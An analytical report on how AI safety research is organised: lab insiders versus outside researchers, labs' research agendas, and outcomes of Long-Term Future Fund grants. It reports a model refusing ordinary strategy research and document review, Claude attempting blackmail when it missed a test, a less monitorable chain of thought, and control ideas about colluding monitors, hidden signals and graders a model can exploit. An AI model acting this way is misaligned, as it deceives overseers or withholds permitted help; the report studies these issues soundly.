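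Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of conscious access inspired much of the J-lens study, had information about the study and influence over it while the paper was still changing. They exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026, and asked whether concepts enter Claude's internal workspace abruptly, as their theory holds that thoughts enter human awareness. The Anthropic team added an experiment in which the model read a blend of two country names. Early layers represented the two countries roughly in proportion to the blend, but from the middle layers onward the activations switched sharply to one country or the other.

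The other commentators had less influence on the paper but could criticize it in public. Anthropic gave Nanda a draft and published his doubts even though he works for a competitor. Researchers at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote that the case for a workspace in the full sense was not conclusive. Outside evaluators such as METR are also partial insiders, and the terms of their access matter more because people rely on their verdicts.

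These examples support only part of the argument. Anthropic shared drafts and staff time, which took few resources and can't expose a model's weights. Sharing the weights, user data or training systems would be riskier, because each new kind of access makes a lab harder to secure. Supporters of partial-insider roles answer that secure organizations already distinguish many levels of access, and that labs restrict what their own employees can see. This is a good answer for access to activations or fine-tuning through a controlled interface, but a weaker one for influence, since a company may listen to outsiders and is still unlikely to let them veto a release.

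Researchers who want such a role can start by getting a promising result on an open-weight model and then asking a lab to repeat the experiment on a closed one, which lab staff can do without handing over the weights. An outsider who agrees to restrictions on publishing or criticism in return for this help would give up much of the advantage of not being an employee.

### What it costs to work inside

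Employees have less control over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that publication review, which they called an "enormous apparatus", put people off some projects. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

Both 2026 studies show that labs publish some unfavorable findings about their own models. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes attempts blackmail when it doesn't recognize a test, and OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor. But outsiders can't tell how many papers a company has held back. OpenAI also released its overview on the day of the launch, too late for other researchers to use it in arguing about whether to launch.

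Commercial priorities also affect the choice of topics. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the business and that there was still room for research not aimed at a product. He suspects this is harder now. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. When a company pulls back from a topic, for whatever reason, employees who leave to continue that work can't take the company's models with them.

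Inside knowledge also doesn't always decide what a company does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that described monitoring chains of thought as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. About a year later, OpenAI released a model whose chain of thought is less informative. The company says that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research. The drop might have been larger without people inside arguing for monitorability, but outsiders can't check.

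Even when a lab acts on its own findings, its rivals may not. Experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Rivals do pick up some safety methods. Nanda, for example, wants to use the J-lens when auditing Google's Gemini models. But the J-lens is cheap and doesn't slow a product down, and persuading a competitor to give up a more efficient design would be much harder.

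### The labs' case for joining safety to model building

Anthropic argued in 2023 that, besides doing the research, someone has to build an organization that can quickly put the results into real systems. For example, when OpenAI launched Astra, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever the released model uses tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It also requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them. A charity could have designed either measure but couldn't have made OpenAI adopt it.

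Labs also have a legitimate reason to keep some research secret. Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish work that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in the field. That justifies withholding a safety paper that would help others build stronger systems, but not one that would only embarrass the company.

Anthropic hopes commercial pressure will encourage other developers to invest in safety research that makes models more useful. This is plausible for training methods whose effects customers notice, but it doesn't apply to monitors that use up computing power or audits that delay a launch. Anthropic has also acknowledged that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

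The case for working inside a frontier lab is strongest for people whose teams influence how the company trains, monitors or releases its models. A lab employee who lacks that influence and studies general properties of language models could do much of the same work elsewhere on open-weight models, and publish it without approval from communications staff.

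## What are researchers outside the labs advised to work on?

Most people who want to do safety research will do it outside a frontier lab, by choice or because the labs have few openings. Two labs and several people who don't work at labs have published advice for them. The advice varies mostly with who the adviser thinks will use the research.

### Problems that AI developers want solved

In January 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which tries to prevent catastrophes from future AI systems, published a list of open problems called *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. The list is for AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk but struggle to find a concrete project. The team asked what research people could do now that developers would find useful for making future systems safe. It called the result a "tasting menu" and said it wanted many of the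 items done but lacked the capacity to do them itself.

Much of the list is about measurement. Anthropic wants better tests of what models can do, such as carrying out new research or finishing open-ended tasks, with human results for comparison. Models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, and a high score often overstates their effect on the real world. Tests of alignment were worse, since they mostly checked surface properties such as refusing harmful requests. Anthropic would rather test whether a model has goals of its own, whether it hides them, and when it would knowingly mislead someone. A model that could do great harm but behaves well in the laboratory is difficult to assess. Claude's blackmail attempts appeared only after researchers suppressed its signs of recognizing a test, so good behaviour in a laboratory may not show that a model is safe.

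Other items are about control, which means deploying a model with safeguards that would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. A weaker but trusted model can check a stronger one's work, as when GPT-3.5 screens code written by GPT-4. A second copy of the strong model would be a more capable checker, but the two might collude. Anthropic suggests rewording the first model's output before the checker reads it, which could remove a hidden signal. Researchers can also train simple classifiers, called probes, to detect signs of bad behaviour in a model's activations, such as signs that it is writing insecure code. The probes usually have to learn from artificial examples, so they may fail on real cases.

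The list also includes scalable oversight, and one proposal shows how modest the equipment can be. Suppose R* is the true score for an answer, and R is the score from a human grader who makes predictable mistakes. A model that understands the mistakes can earn a high R with answers it knows are wrong. In real training nobody has R*, so nobody can measure the damage. Anthropic suggests building an artificial setting in which researchers do have it:

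1. Start with tasks that have a known true score, R*, and add systematic errors to get R.
2. Make sure the model understands the errors, for example by describing some of them in its instructions.
3. Train the model on R, perhaps with a technique that is supposed to help.
4. Score the trained model with R*.

If the technique works, a model trained with it should score higher on R* than one trained on R alone. One candidate technique is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Another is to train only on cases where researchers are very confident that the grader is right. This design doesn't require a frontier model or a lab's private data, so a university group could run it on an open-weight model.

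Another suggestion is to train a model to report its plans in a board game, then check the reports against its later moves. Researchers could also build a set of models with similar abilities but different personalities and see which ones behave badly in unfamiliar situations. For jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do something it normally refuses, Anthropic wants benchmarks that measure whether the answer would actually help someone cause harm.

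The list has become a less reliable guide to which problems lack researchers since January 2025. Anthropic described the faithfulness of models' written reasoning as underexplored, but by the end of 2025 Arb Research estimated that between 10 and 100 people were working on monitoring such reasoning. A newcomer should check that a topic is still neglected before choosing it for that reason.

### Insurance against the labs being wrong

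OpenAI gave outsiders different advice when it announced its grant to The Alignment Project in 2026. It devotes much of its own effort to methods that can keep pace with more capable models, and would like outsiders to develop alternative frameworks and test different assumptions. The Alignment Project funds work in fields such as computational complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

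OpenAI argues that foundational and "uncorrelated" work would be especially important if today's main methods turn out not to scale, or if a breakthrough changes what the alignment problem looks like. If every group builds on human feedback and it fails for more capable systems, all their projects fail together. Complexity theorists already study when a weak verifier can check the claims of a much stronger prover, and their theorems don't depend on how anyone trains a language model. However, the assumptions behind those theorems might never hold for a real AI system.

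The two labs' advice conflicts less than it seems to. Someone with a good idea for an experiment on oversight can follow Anthropic's advice, and a cryptographer can follow OpenAI's. But a funder with a fixed budget has to divide it between the two. A funder who is confident in the labs' current methods should spend more on Anthropic's list, while one who isn't has a reason to fund theory even if most of it is never used.

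OpenAI's grant of about £5.6 million makes up roughly a fifth of the fund, but OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects get the money. The grant pays for more of the proposals that the fund's reviewers had already vetted.

### Work that is better done by someone the lab can't fire

A mid-2026 LessWrong essay on the role of outsiders makes the most detailed case for dividing the work. Its author thinks the 500 most effective outsiders currently do more good than any single lab or government, but expects their share to fall as many of them join labs, employees get better AI tools, and the most urgent tasks become ones that only employees can do. The author guesses that outsiders now have about twice the impact of the leading lab and may have half its impact in the critical period.

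The author then divides 100 points among the reasons why outsiders matter. The author admits that these points are impressions, so they shouldn't be treated as measurements, but they are a useful guide to the argument. Only 4 points are for reducing the risk from a well-run lab, while 44 are for making badly run labs safer, more sensible or slower.

The low figure for well-run labs follows from a guess that employees are 3 to 100 times more productive than outsiders at reducing the risk from their own lab. Employees have better models, more computing power, and unpublished results on the techniques their lab already uses, and they can get permission to put new techniques into practice. The author concludes that outsiders who want to make such a lab safer should probably join it.

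This range is too wide to settle the practical question. If the true figure is 3, a donor could roughly make up the difference by funding three outsiders in place of each employee, but at 100 that would be hopeless. The figure must also vary by task, since the estimate is plausible for tuning a monitor on OpenAI's internal traffic but much less plausible for the oversight experiment with R and R*. It also doesn't help the many qualified people whom the labs don't hire.

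Which lab the employee works for also matters. A commenter on Cleo Nardo's LessWrong post *Model access for third-parties* (2026) points out that only one company can be in the lead when safety work matters most, so safety researchers at every other lab will then be outsiders to that company. The commenter therefore expects most good safety work to happen outside the leading company.

The essay on outsiders still suggests some tasks for them when a lab is well run. They can do conceptual work, which AI tools don't yet speed up much, so lab employees' better tools give them less of an advantage. They can keep sensitive research away from a lab that leaks. They might also repeat a lab's safety experiments, in case a misaligned AI or a disloyal employee has tampered with the originals. The author considers the last idea rather far-fetched.

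At a less careful lab, a group of 10 to 30 safety-minded employees might control about 3 percent of the computing power. They would be too busy installing safeguards to invent new ones, so outsiders could develop techniques on open-weight models and hand them over. Outsiders could also do safety research with large capability externalities, meaning research that would help the rest of the lab build more powerful AI. But the author isn't enthusiastic about these options either, and again thinks it is probably better to join the employees or move to a better lab. This is odd, given that the category is worth 15 of the 100 points.

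The essay is more convincing on changing labs' incentives. Employees are well placed to explain a risk to their managers, but outsiders are better placed to explain it to governments and the public because the lab can't fire them or hold them to a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can also test models for dangerous abilities without being suspected of hiding bad results to avoid regulation or exaggerating good ones to impress investors. They can look for flaws in a lab's safety case too, although the author expects officials and the public to find these arguments increasingly hard to follow.

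If governments take a larger part in AI development, they will need people without a stake in any lab to audit models and check companies' claims. The author gives this 9 points. Techniques that any lab can adopt get only 1 point, even though the author guesses that work done inside a lab loses about 20 percent of its value because it is harder for rivals to use. The 1-point score seems too low. A safety method is worth much more if five companies use it than if only one does, and a charity has no commercial reason to keep its methods from any of them.

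### Writing rules for models

In *Outsiders should focus on specs/constitutions (among other things)*, Nardo recommends a project that needs almost no technical skill, which is proposing changes to the documents that set out how labs want their models to behave. Anthropic's is Claude's constitution, and OpenAI's is the Model Spec. Both are public and written in ordinary language, so an expert on coups, for example, could draft a passage about how a model should respond to someone trying to seize power.

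A lab can also adopt a paragraph more easily than a new safety technique, which its engineers would have to rebuild for the company's private software. Retraining a model on the new text is expensive, but this is also true when an employee suggests the text. Nardo advises people to write about threats a lab hasn't considered, because outsiders are unlikely to change the lab's position on general questions such as how far a model should defer to humans.

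Commenters raised two good objections. A constitution doesn't help if the model ignores it, which is the main worry for many alignment researchers. Outsiders also can't test their suggestions properly, since they get no feedback until the lab releases its next model. A researcher could partly address the second objection by training an open-weight model on each of two versions of a passage and comparing the results, though these would be only a rough guide to what Claude would do.

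Nardo gives the highest rank to evaluating near-term risks and talking to lab leaders and policymakers, followed by forecasting and testing labs' safety cases. Developing safety techniques comes one level below these. Nardo disagrees here with Anthropic, whose list includes many techniques.

Model restrictions can hinder even conceptual work. When Nardo wrote that safeguards on public models didn't seem to be hindering outside safety researchers, several people disagreed. One said that cybersecurity restrictions had become a huge problem for control research. Another, at the research nonprofit Forethought, said that Anthropic's Fable model had fairly often refused to help with strategy research, including reviewing documents. These are anecdotes from the model's first days, but they come from people doing the kinds of work that outsiders are supposed to be suited to.

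### Working where companies use AI

A security practitioner at a software company thinks safety specialists should work at firms that use AI as well as at labs, because some failures occur only when the AI is in use.

Practices in older industries support the argument. Airlines have their own safety staff even though Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft, and hospitals report side effects that a drug's manufacturer couldn't have found in its trials. After the financial crisis, US regulators told banks to have independent people challenge the mathematical models they relied on, including models they had bought. Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, a bank that uses AI to score loan applications will have to monitor the system, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI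 Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

These comparisons show that companies that use AI need someone to do safety work, but not that this person should be an alignment researcher. An airline's safety manager doesn't redesign the engine. Similarly, a bank's AI team can't retrain Claude, but it can limit what an agent is allowed to do, watch for strange behaviour and shut the agent off.

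A job at such a company does give a researcher access to data that outsiders lack. Strauss and colleagues found that outsiders struggle to study harms after release because AI companies hold the usage logs. A hospital that uses an AI system has records of its own use and of what happened to the patients. A researcher there could find out how often the system's mistakes reach a doctor and how often the doctor notices. An AI lab would need the hospital's help to learn that. The hospital's lawyers might not allow the results to be published, so the researcher should ask about that before taking the job.

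### Where the advisers disagree

| Topic | Who recommends it to outsiders | Doubts and limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing what models can do | Anthropic; the essay on outsiders | Anthropic wants weapons-related tests to take place in secured labs, with governments |
| Ways to detect misaligned models | Anthropic | The essay on outsiders would mostly leave auditing tools to lab employees |
| Control and monitoring techniques | Anthropic; the essay on outsiders, for labs with few safety staff | Nardo ranks developing techniques below evaluating risks |
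| Supervising systems more capable than people | Anthropic | OpenAI says outsiders often find work on frontier models difficult |
| Theory and conceptual work | OpenAI; the essay on outsiders | Some of it may never apply to real systems |
| Criticizing labs' safety cases | Nardo; the essay on outsiders | Officials and the public may not be able to follow the arguments |
| Proposing rules for models | Nardo | Commenters say it avoids the hardest problems and is difficult to test |
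| Safety at companies that use AI | The software-company practitioner | It suits security and monitoring better than alignment research |

The disagreement about detecting misaligned models matters most to someone choosing a project. The essay on outsiders leaves auditing tools to lab employees, on the prediction that they will be faster because AI will speed up that work and they will have the best AI. But Anthropic wrote its list partly because it couldn't do everything on it, and a slower team is better than none. The essay's argument is stronger against a project that would compete directly with a lab's own team, so it is worth asking someone at a lab whether a team there is already doing the work before starting.

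### Whose needs does the advice serve?

Anthropic's team says openly that its list directs outsiders towards the labs' needs. There is good reason for this, because a safety technique protects nobody until a developer uses it. But labs already publish heavily on several of the topics, including interpretability and robustness. Anthropic is also large enough that it could hire people for at least some of the problems it lacks the capacity to work on. If charities pay for that research instead, they are partly subsidizing Anthropic's priorities.

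Asking what developers will find useful also steers researchers away from work for other users. If an outside team finds a flaw in a safety case and a government delays the model's release, the result is useful to the government but very unwelcome to the developer. Anthropic doesn't always apply its question so narrowly. For example, it justifies better capability tests by saying that society needs experts to agree on what AI can do. Still, researchers who asked only this question would tend to neglect criticism of the labs.

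OpenAI's advice has a different bias. Its announcement doesn't mention outside scrutiny of its own models, and theoretical work such as game theory is unlikely to produce results that embarrass the company. The omission may just be because the announcement was about a research fund, and OpenAI did take part in METR's assessment of AI agents inside frontier companies. Still, the announcement's description of useful independent research is incomplete.

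### Have labs used outsiders' work?

The best example is AI control. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research published a paper on it in 2023. In mid-2024, the labs in Delaney and colleagues' count weren't yet publishing on it. Six months later, control was a main heading in Anthropic's list, which cites the Redwood paper and describes its monitoring schemes. By the end of 2025, two labs had control teams. Anthropic's citation makes it likely that Redwood influenced the labs, though they might have reached the idea anyway.

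Redwood's paper came out about a year before Anthropic's list, so Redwood wasn't responding to it. If anything, Redwood influenced the labs' advice. The nonprofit picked a topic that the labs weren't publishing on, and the labs later recommended it to everyone else. This is only one success, and nobody has a list of outside ideas that the labs ignored to compare it with.

Jailbreaks may be another example. Academics, UK AISI and people on social media kept publishing ways to break the safeguards on public models, and labs put more effort into robustness. The essay on outsiders cautiously suggests that these attacks caused the extra effort. Labs also had their own reasons, since customers don't want a chatbot that strangers can turn against them. But outsiders can embarrass a company in public more easily than its employees can, and here that may have helped about as much as inventing a defence.

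The evidence on constitutions is weaker. Nardo points out that Claude's constitution thanks 17 outside commenters by name, including Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo, a Catholic bishop and a Harvard law professor. This shows that Anthropic asked a wide range of people for criticism. Finding out whether it took their advice would require comparing their comments with the drafts before and after.

None of these cases began with a lab publishing a list of requests. A lab could make its next list much easier to judge by reporting which outside results it had used since the last one, and in which models. Until then, outsiders who want a lab to adopt their work will have to rely on knowing people there. *Let's have more partial insiders* advises outsiders to become the recognized expert on a topic small enough for one organization to cover, and to keep criticizing the labs.

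## How well have grant-funded independent researchers done?

Many AI safety researchers without an employer have relied on small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations to support people and groups working on catastrophic risks. The fund published its reasons for many of those grants, along with its doubts. It recorded the results much less carefully, so there is often little evidence of what the grants achieved.

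### How a personal grant works

An applicant describes a project and asks for a sum. One of the fund's managers looks into the proposal, often by reading the applicant's earlier work and asking other researchers about it, and may adjust the budget. The fund's chair and the director of its parent organization then check the amount.

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the fund paid out 327 grants in the 16 months from January 2022, totaling $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each. It accepted 37.4 percent of applications, or half if one excludes those it rejected immediately. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer.

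The average grant isn't typical of what a person working alone got, because the total includes conferences, biosecurity projects and organizations. A governance institute got $401,537 and a student on a summer course got $745. More than 20 of the grants paid for six months of AI safety research or study. For individuals, these ranged from about $4,500 for self-study to $70,000 for writing an overview of alignment research and starting to contribute to it. A team of four got more.

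Managers often aim to pay new grantees about 70 percent of what they would earn in industry. They don't want to lose good researchers to tech companies, but they also don't want to attract people who mainly like being paid without supervision. The grants don't include health insurance, an office or administrative help. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thinks self-employed people need 20 to 40 percent more than employees to cover such costs. On those figures, someone who could earn $200,000 in industry would get a grant of $140,000, equivalent to a salary of about $100,000 to $117,000.

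Grantees who want to continue must reapply, and a manager then reviews what they did with the earlier money. Joe Collman got his third grant, $35,000, in 2021. Adam Gleave, the manager who assessed it, liked his ideas but would have expected more finished work after several years of funding, and planned to give more weight to concrete output next time.

### Eleven grants from 2021

It is fairer to judge the Long-Term Future Fund by every grant of one kind from a fixed period, because picking out the grantees who became well known would make it look better than it was. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers one round, and *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) covers the next. The two rounds include 11 grants for alignment research outside a regular job, not counting money for tuition, forecasting and training programmes. Alexander Turner and Nick Hay are borderline cases, because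 Turner was a doctoral student and Hay was a visiting scholar.

| Researcher | Grant | Working with | Further grants by name, January 2022 to April 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nick Hay | $150,000 | Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell at Berkeley | None |
| Alex Flint | $80,000 | Nobody mentioned | None |
| David Manheim | $80,000 | A group of researchers | None |
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 | Evan Hubinger, about an hour a week | None |
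| Joe Collman | $35,000 | Nobody mentioned | None |
| John Wentworth | $35,000 | Nobody mentioned | $180,000 |
| Anonymous | $33,000 | An established safety organization | Unknown |
| Alexander Turner | $30,000 | His university | $31,500, $115,411 (with a team) and $220,000 |
| James Bernardi | $28,320 | Michael Cohen at Oxford | None |
| David Reber | $3,273 | Michael Cohen at Oxford | None |
| Marc-Everin Carauleanu | $2,491 | Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea | None |

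The grants total $537,084, and the median is $35,000. Eight of the 11 people had a supervisor, a university or collaborators, so most of them weren't working alone.

Only Turner and Wentworth are known to have received more money from the fund in this period. A second grant shows that a manager valued the first, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a researcher failed. Someone who finds a job stops applying, and Shimi was looking for a job when he got his grant. Others may have taken later grants anonymously or found another funder.

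Turner has the fullest record. The fund had already given him $30,000 in both 2019 and 2020. He had worked with DeepMind's safety team on ways to limit an AI system's side effects, and other researchers told the fund they had found his work useful. Habryka was never excited about Turner's choice of topics. He also regretted the formal style of Turner's theorems about when AI systems would seek power, because it led readers to overestimate what the theorems showed. But in the report by Bergal and colleagues, he called the grants to Turner probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka expected from directions Habryka had thought fruitless. Habryka isn't a neutral judge, since he had recommended the earlier grants, but he was admitting that he had been at least partly wrong about the research.

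The other grantees had less to show by the time the fund described their work. Collman had identified a new problem with debate as a method of oversight and proposed a fix, which Gleave couldn't fully assess without a detailed write-up. Habryka ranked Flint's essays among the best work by independent researchers because they exposed assumptions in how the field stated its problems. Shimi had published a literature review on goal-directedness that Gleave thought was an excellent introduction. All of this work predates the 2021 grants and was a reason for making them, so it can't count as their result.

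The fund gave Reber $3,273 to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Cohen had designed on paper. By the July round, Reber had stopped working with Cohen, and the fund gave Bernardi $28,320 to work on the same project for eight months.

### What became of Wentworth's test?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that some concepts fit the structure of the world so well that very different minds, including trained AI models, will tend to arrive at them. If it is true, a model may already represent the things people care about in a form people could recognize, which would make alignment easier.

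The fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools to test this. Four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one didn't rate it. Hubinger, who wrote the recommendation, found the work very exciting. He didn't expect the results to change his mind much about whether models might turn out aligned "by default", but Wentworth's earlier essays were good enough that he would have supported him anyway.

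In September 2022, the fund gave Wentworth $180,000 for a year of research on applications of natural abstraction. The fund's one-line entry for the grant gives no account of how the test had turned out. Arb Research still listed natural abstractions as an active agenda in 2025.

This suggests that the first grant was good value as support for a research programme, without settling whether the hypothesis is true. Managers would hardly have paid five times as much for work on applications if the test had clearly refuted the hypothesis, but a clear confirmation would presumably have attracted more than the handful of researchers Arb Research estimated.

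### An outside review of earlier grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed 23 grants worth $803,650 from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, then compared what he found with the grant's goals.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
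| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere summed this up as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent and found it intuitively disappointing, though he added that it might reflect the right amount of risk. His estimate is lower than the rate in his own table, where 11 of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected, even if all six grants with unknown outcomes are counted as failures. Counting those six as successes would raise the rate to 74 percent. Weighted by money, the low estimate is about 41 percent, because the grants with unknown outcomes were larger than average.

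The unknown grants may include successes, since Sempere followed up on some grantees with little online presence and learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Sempere also rated grants relative to expectations, so a modest project that met its goal counts as a success. The successes include a community centre in Moscow, which used $50,000 to stay open until it could support itself, and a series of videos about alignment. The review therefore doesn't give a success rate for independent research.

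Sempere found that most individuals with a research direction had produced visible results. Those who hadn't seemed to have vaguer plans, though he admitted that he might be calling the plans vague because they had failed. He also found that grantees with experience of the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. Readers can't check most of these judgements because he published only two of his individual evaluations, to avoid embarrassing people who had taken reasonable risks. He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

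In one later, even more informal check, a forum commenter spent about 20 minutes looking up some 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund. At least 14 were doing work the commenter considered clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or catastrophic risk, and the other four were hard to trace. This is an encouraging sign that people stay in the field, but the definition of relevant work is very broad, and the check didn't measure the quality of their research.

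### Working without colleagues

The people who awarded these grants had their own doubts about independent research. Gleave set a fairly high bar for long projects because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He made an exception for Shimi, who had finished a doctorate in computer science and could talk every week with Hubinger, then at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

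Another manager, Daniel Eth, described the dangers of independent research when he recommended a third grant for Tegan McCaslin, who studied how quickly AI might advance. A lone researcher can drift away from the questions that matter to the field. Few people comment on their unfinished work, so mistakes last longer and skills improve more slowly. Good research may also go unread when no organization circulates it, which Eth thought had already happened to McCaslin. He advised her to post more drafts in public.

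Posting drafts helps only if someone competent reads them. Habryka noticed that every participant in the second AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers, had produced something, but he could find no comments on any of it from alignment researchers. When he surveyed former participants for the May 2021 round, some reported large benefits, but he still thought the camp had too few mentors. Newer programmes have made mentors easier to find. One of them, then called SERI MATS, pairs newcomers with established researchers, and Bergal and colleagues report that many of its participants moved on to independent grants, sometimes with the same mentor.

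Short grants also expose researchers to funding delays. In July 2023 the fund had about $993,000 in reserve after spending roughly $1 million a month that spring. It put on hold about 40 percent of the grants it would otherwise have made. In the comments on Long-Term Future Fund (2023), the forum version of the report, someone who had applied in late April wrote that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply. The fund apologized. A salaried employee can usually wait out such a delay, but someone whose last grant has just ended may have to take another job.

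The main argument for working this way anyway is freedom. Flint, for example, wanted to study the "frames that we don't know we're using", which a lab manager would be unlikely to assign. McCaslin compared biological evolution with machine learning, a subject that Eth thought many academics would dismiss as too speculative. Hubinger wanted researchers with a good record to have "a sort of tenure", with money to follow their own judgement even when the funder wasn't convinced. Turner's grants worked a little like that, but unlike a professor's tenure, they ran out after a year and depended on how much donors had recently given the fund.

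A grant can pay for an independent researcher to have a desk among other researchers, as Hay's did at Berkeley, or to work with a mentor. For most newcomers, that seems better than being funded to work at home without knowing anyone in the field. It matters less for someone like Wentworth, whose essays senior researchers were already reading.

### Did the grants buy research or a trial period?

The grants could be good value in two ways. They might have paid for research that is useful to others. They might also have paid for a trial period in which people learned the subject and showed employers what they could do, which can succeed even if nobody ever cites the work.

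The grants were a cheap way to fund research. Gleave wrote in 2021 that he would be very excited to buy an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time for $50, and would lean against it at $200. Shimi's $60,000 for a year comes to about $30 an hour if he worked 2,000 hours. Wentworth's second grant comes to $90 an hour, and he was well past the junior stage. At these rates, the grants can be worthwhile even if many projects fail, as long as a few succeed.

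More of the grants look like trials, though. At least 25 of those in the 2022–23 list were wholly or partly for "upskilling", meaning study or practice. Thomas Larsen, another of the fund's managers, recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom to study the internals of AI models trained to act in simple environments. He also encouraged Bloom to apply to safety organizations, because he thought people were generally more productive there, but he supported the grant because those jobs were so competitive that Bloom might not get one. Bloom later received more funding, and Anthropic mentioned his work in one of its research updates.

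Another former grantee now works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. In a comment on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, the grantee credits the camp with bringing them into the field and says that the work they began there still influences Apollo's research. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the project that followed. This grant appears to have bought both research and a trial. However, the grantee volunteered this example in a discussion about whether the camp deserved more money, and people whose trials were unsuccessful had less reason to comment.

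On this evidence, grants to people with an established record, such as Turner and Wentworth, look like payments for research, while most short grants to newcomers are easier to justify as trials. A funder should say which kind of grant it is making, because the tests of success are different. Judging beginners by what they publish during a six-month grant encourages hasty papers. Wentworth's continued independence would count as a failure if funders judged veterans by whether they found a job.

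### The money in 2025 and 2026

The fund is now closing. According to EA Funds, its parent organization, the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, was announced in 2026. It started with about $1 million and hopes to raise several times more. It will still consider applications from individuals, and most of its grants will be below $150,000.

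EA Funds, however, thinks the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and study grants but lacks organizations able to hire people. It expects fortunes made in AI to bring in much more philanthropic money, which existing organizations couldn't absorb. On this view, the best use of a small grant is to help someone found a new organization. That is a reasonable strategy if the money arrives, but it isn't well suited to a theorist who wants to work alone for three years.

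Other funders make grants of this size. Manifund, an online platform for funding charitable projects, lists grants of $5,000 to $100,000 from 2025 and 2026. They include $41,000 for evaluating AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and $20,000 for Inspect Evals. Many of the recipients are organizations or teams.

AI companies have also contributed funding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, created in late 2023 by four large developers and several philanthropic partners. The Meridian Institute, which first managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. So two funds that supported outside research each lost the team that ran them within about a year and a half. Independent researchers can do little about this except avoid depending on a single funder.

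### The missing comparison

None of this shows what the grantees would have done without the money. Gleave thought that when the fund had supported someone in a PhD, it had most often just sped up their entry into a programme. Bloom planned to look for other funding, and then for an engineering job at a safety organization, if the fund turned him down. If he had found either, he might still have done his research without the grant, though at a different time or place.

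In an invented example, 70 of 100 grantees work in AI safety three years after their grants, which cost $3.7 million in total at the fund's average of $37,000. If 55 of 100 similar applicants whom the fund rejected also work in the field, the grants added 15 researchers, at about $247,000 each. If 68 do, the grants added two, at $1.85 million each. A quick check of 18 grantees can't distinguish these cases, because it includes no rejected applicants.

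The Long-Term Future Fund could identify applicants near its funding cutoff because its managers scored applications. It published fictionalized versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for independent safety research. An evaluator with access to the real files could compare what applicants just above and just below the cutoff had done a few years later.

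The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, and it estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. Some people funded in early 2022 therefore had scores that would have led to rejection a year later. Comparing them with later applicants who had the same scores and were turned down would also give a rough idea of what a grant changes. The comparison would be rough because the job market also changed after 2022 and managers may not have scored consistently.

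The evaluator would need to ask rejected applicants where they got money instead and whether they continued the research unpaid. The evaluator would also need to read some of the work, since someone can have a career in AI safety without benefiting anyone. The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports that include impact assessments. It could make these far more informative by tracking what happens to rejected applicants, starting with its first round.

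## Do universities or dedicated nonprofits suit theoretical alignment research better?

A personal grant often lasts a year or less, and a theoretical question can take ten. A theorist who wants more security can look for a post at a university or at a dedicated nonprofit. The two usually differ like this:

| | University | Dedicated nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job security | Tenure for a few professors, fixed-term contracts for most other researchers | As long as managers and donors want the work |
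| Time for research | Professors also teach, supervise and sit on committees | Close to full-time |
| Junior researchers | Doctoral students, who stay for years | Employees, interns and visitors |
| Hiring | Needs conventional qualifications and a willing department | Whoever the managers choose |
| Checks on quality | Examiners, journals and conferences | Managers, donors and online readers |
| Control of donations | The university can delay or block spending | The organization runs its own accounts |

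Tenure is the best thing a university can offer a theorist, but few people get it. Someone on a two-year university contract may be less secure than a nonprofit employee, and also needs publications that a hiring committee in an established field will respect. A nonprofit researcher can spend years on a question that no journal covers, if donors are willing to wait for results.

### MIRI and the problem of judging its theory

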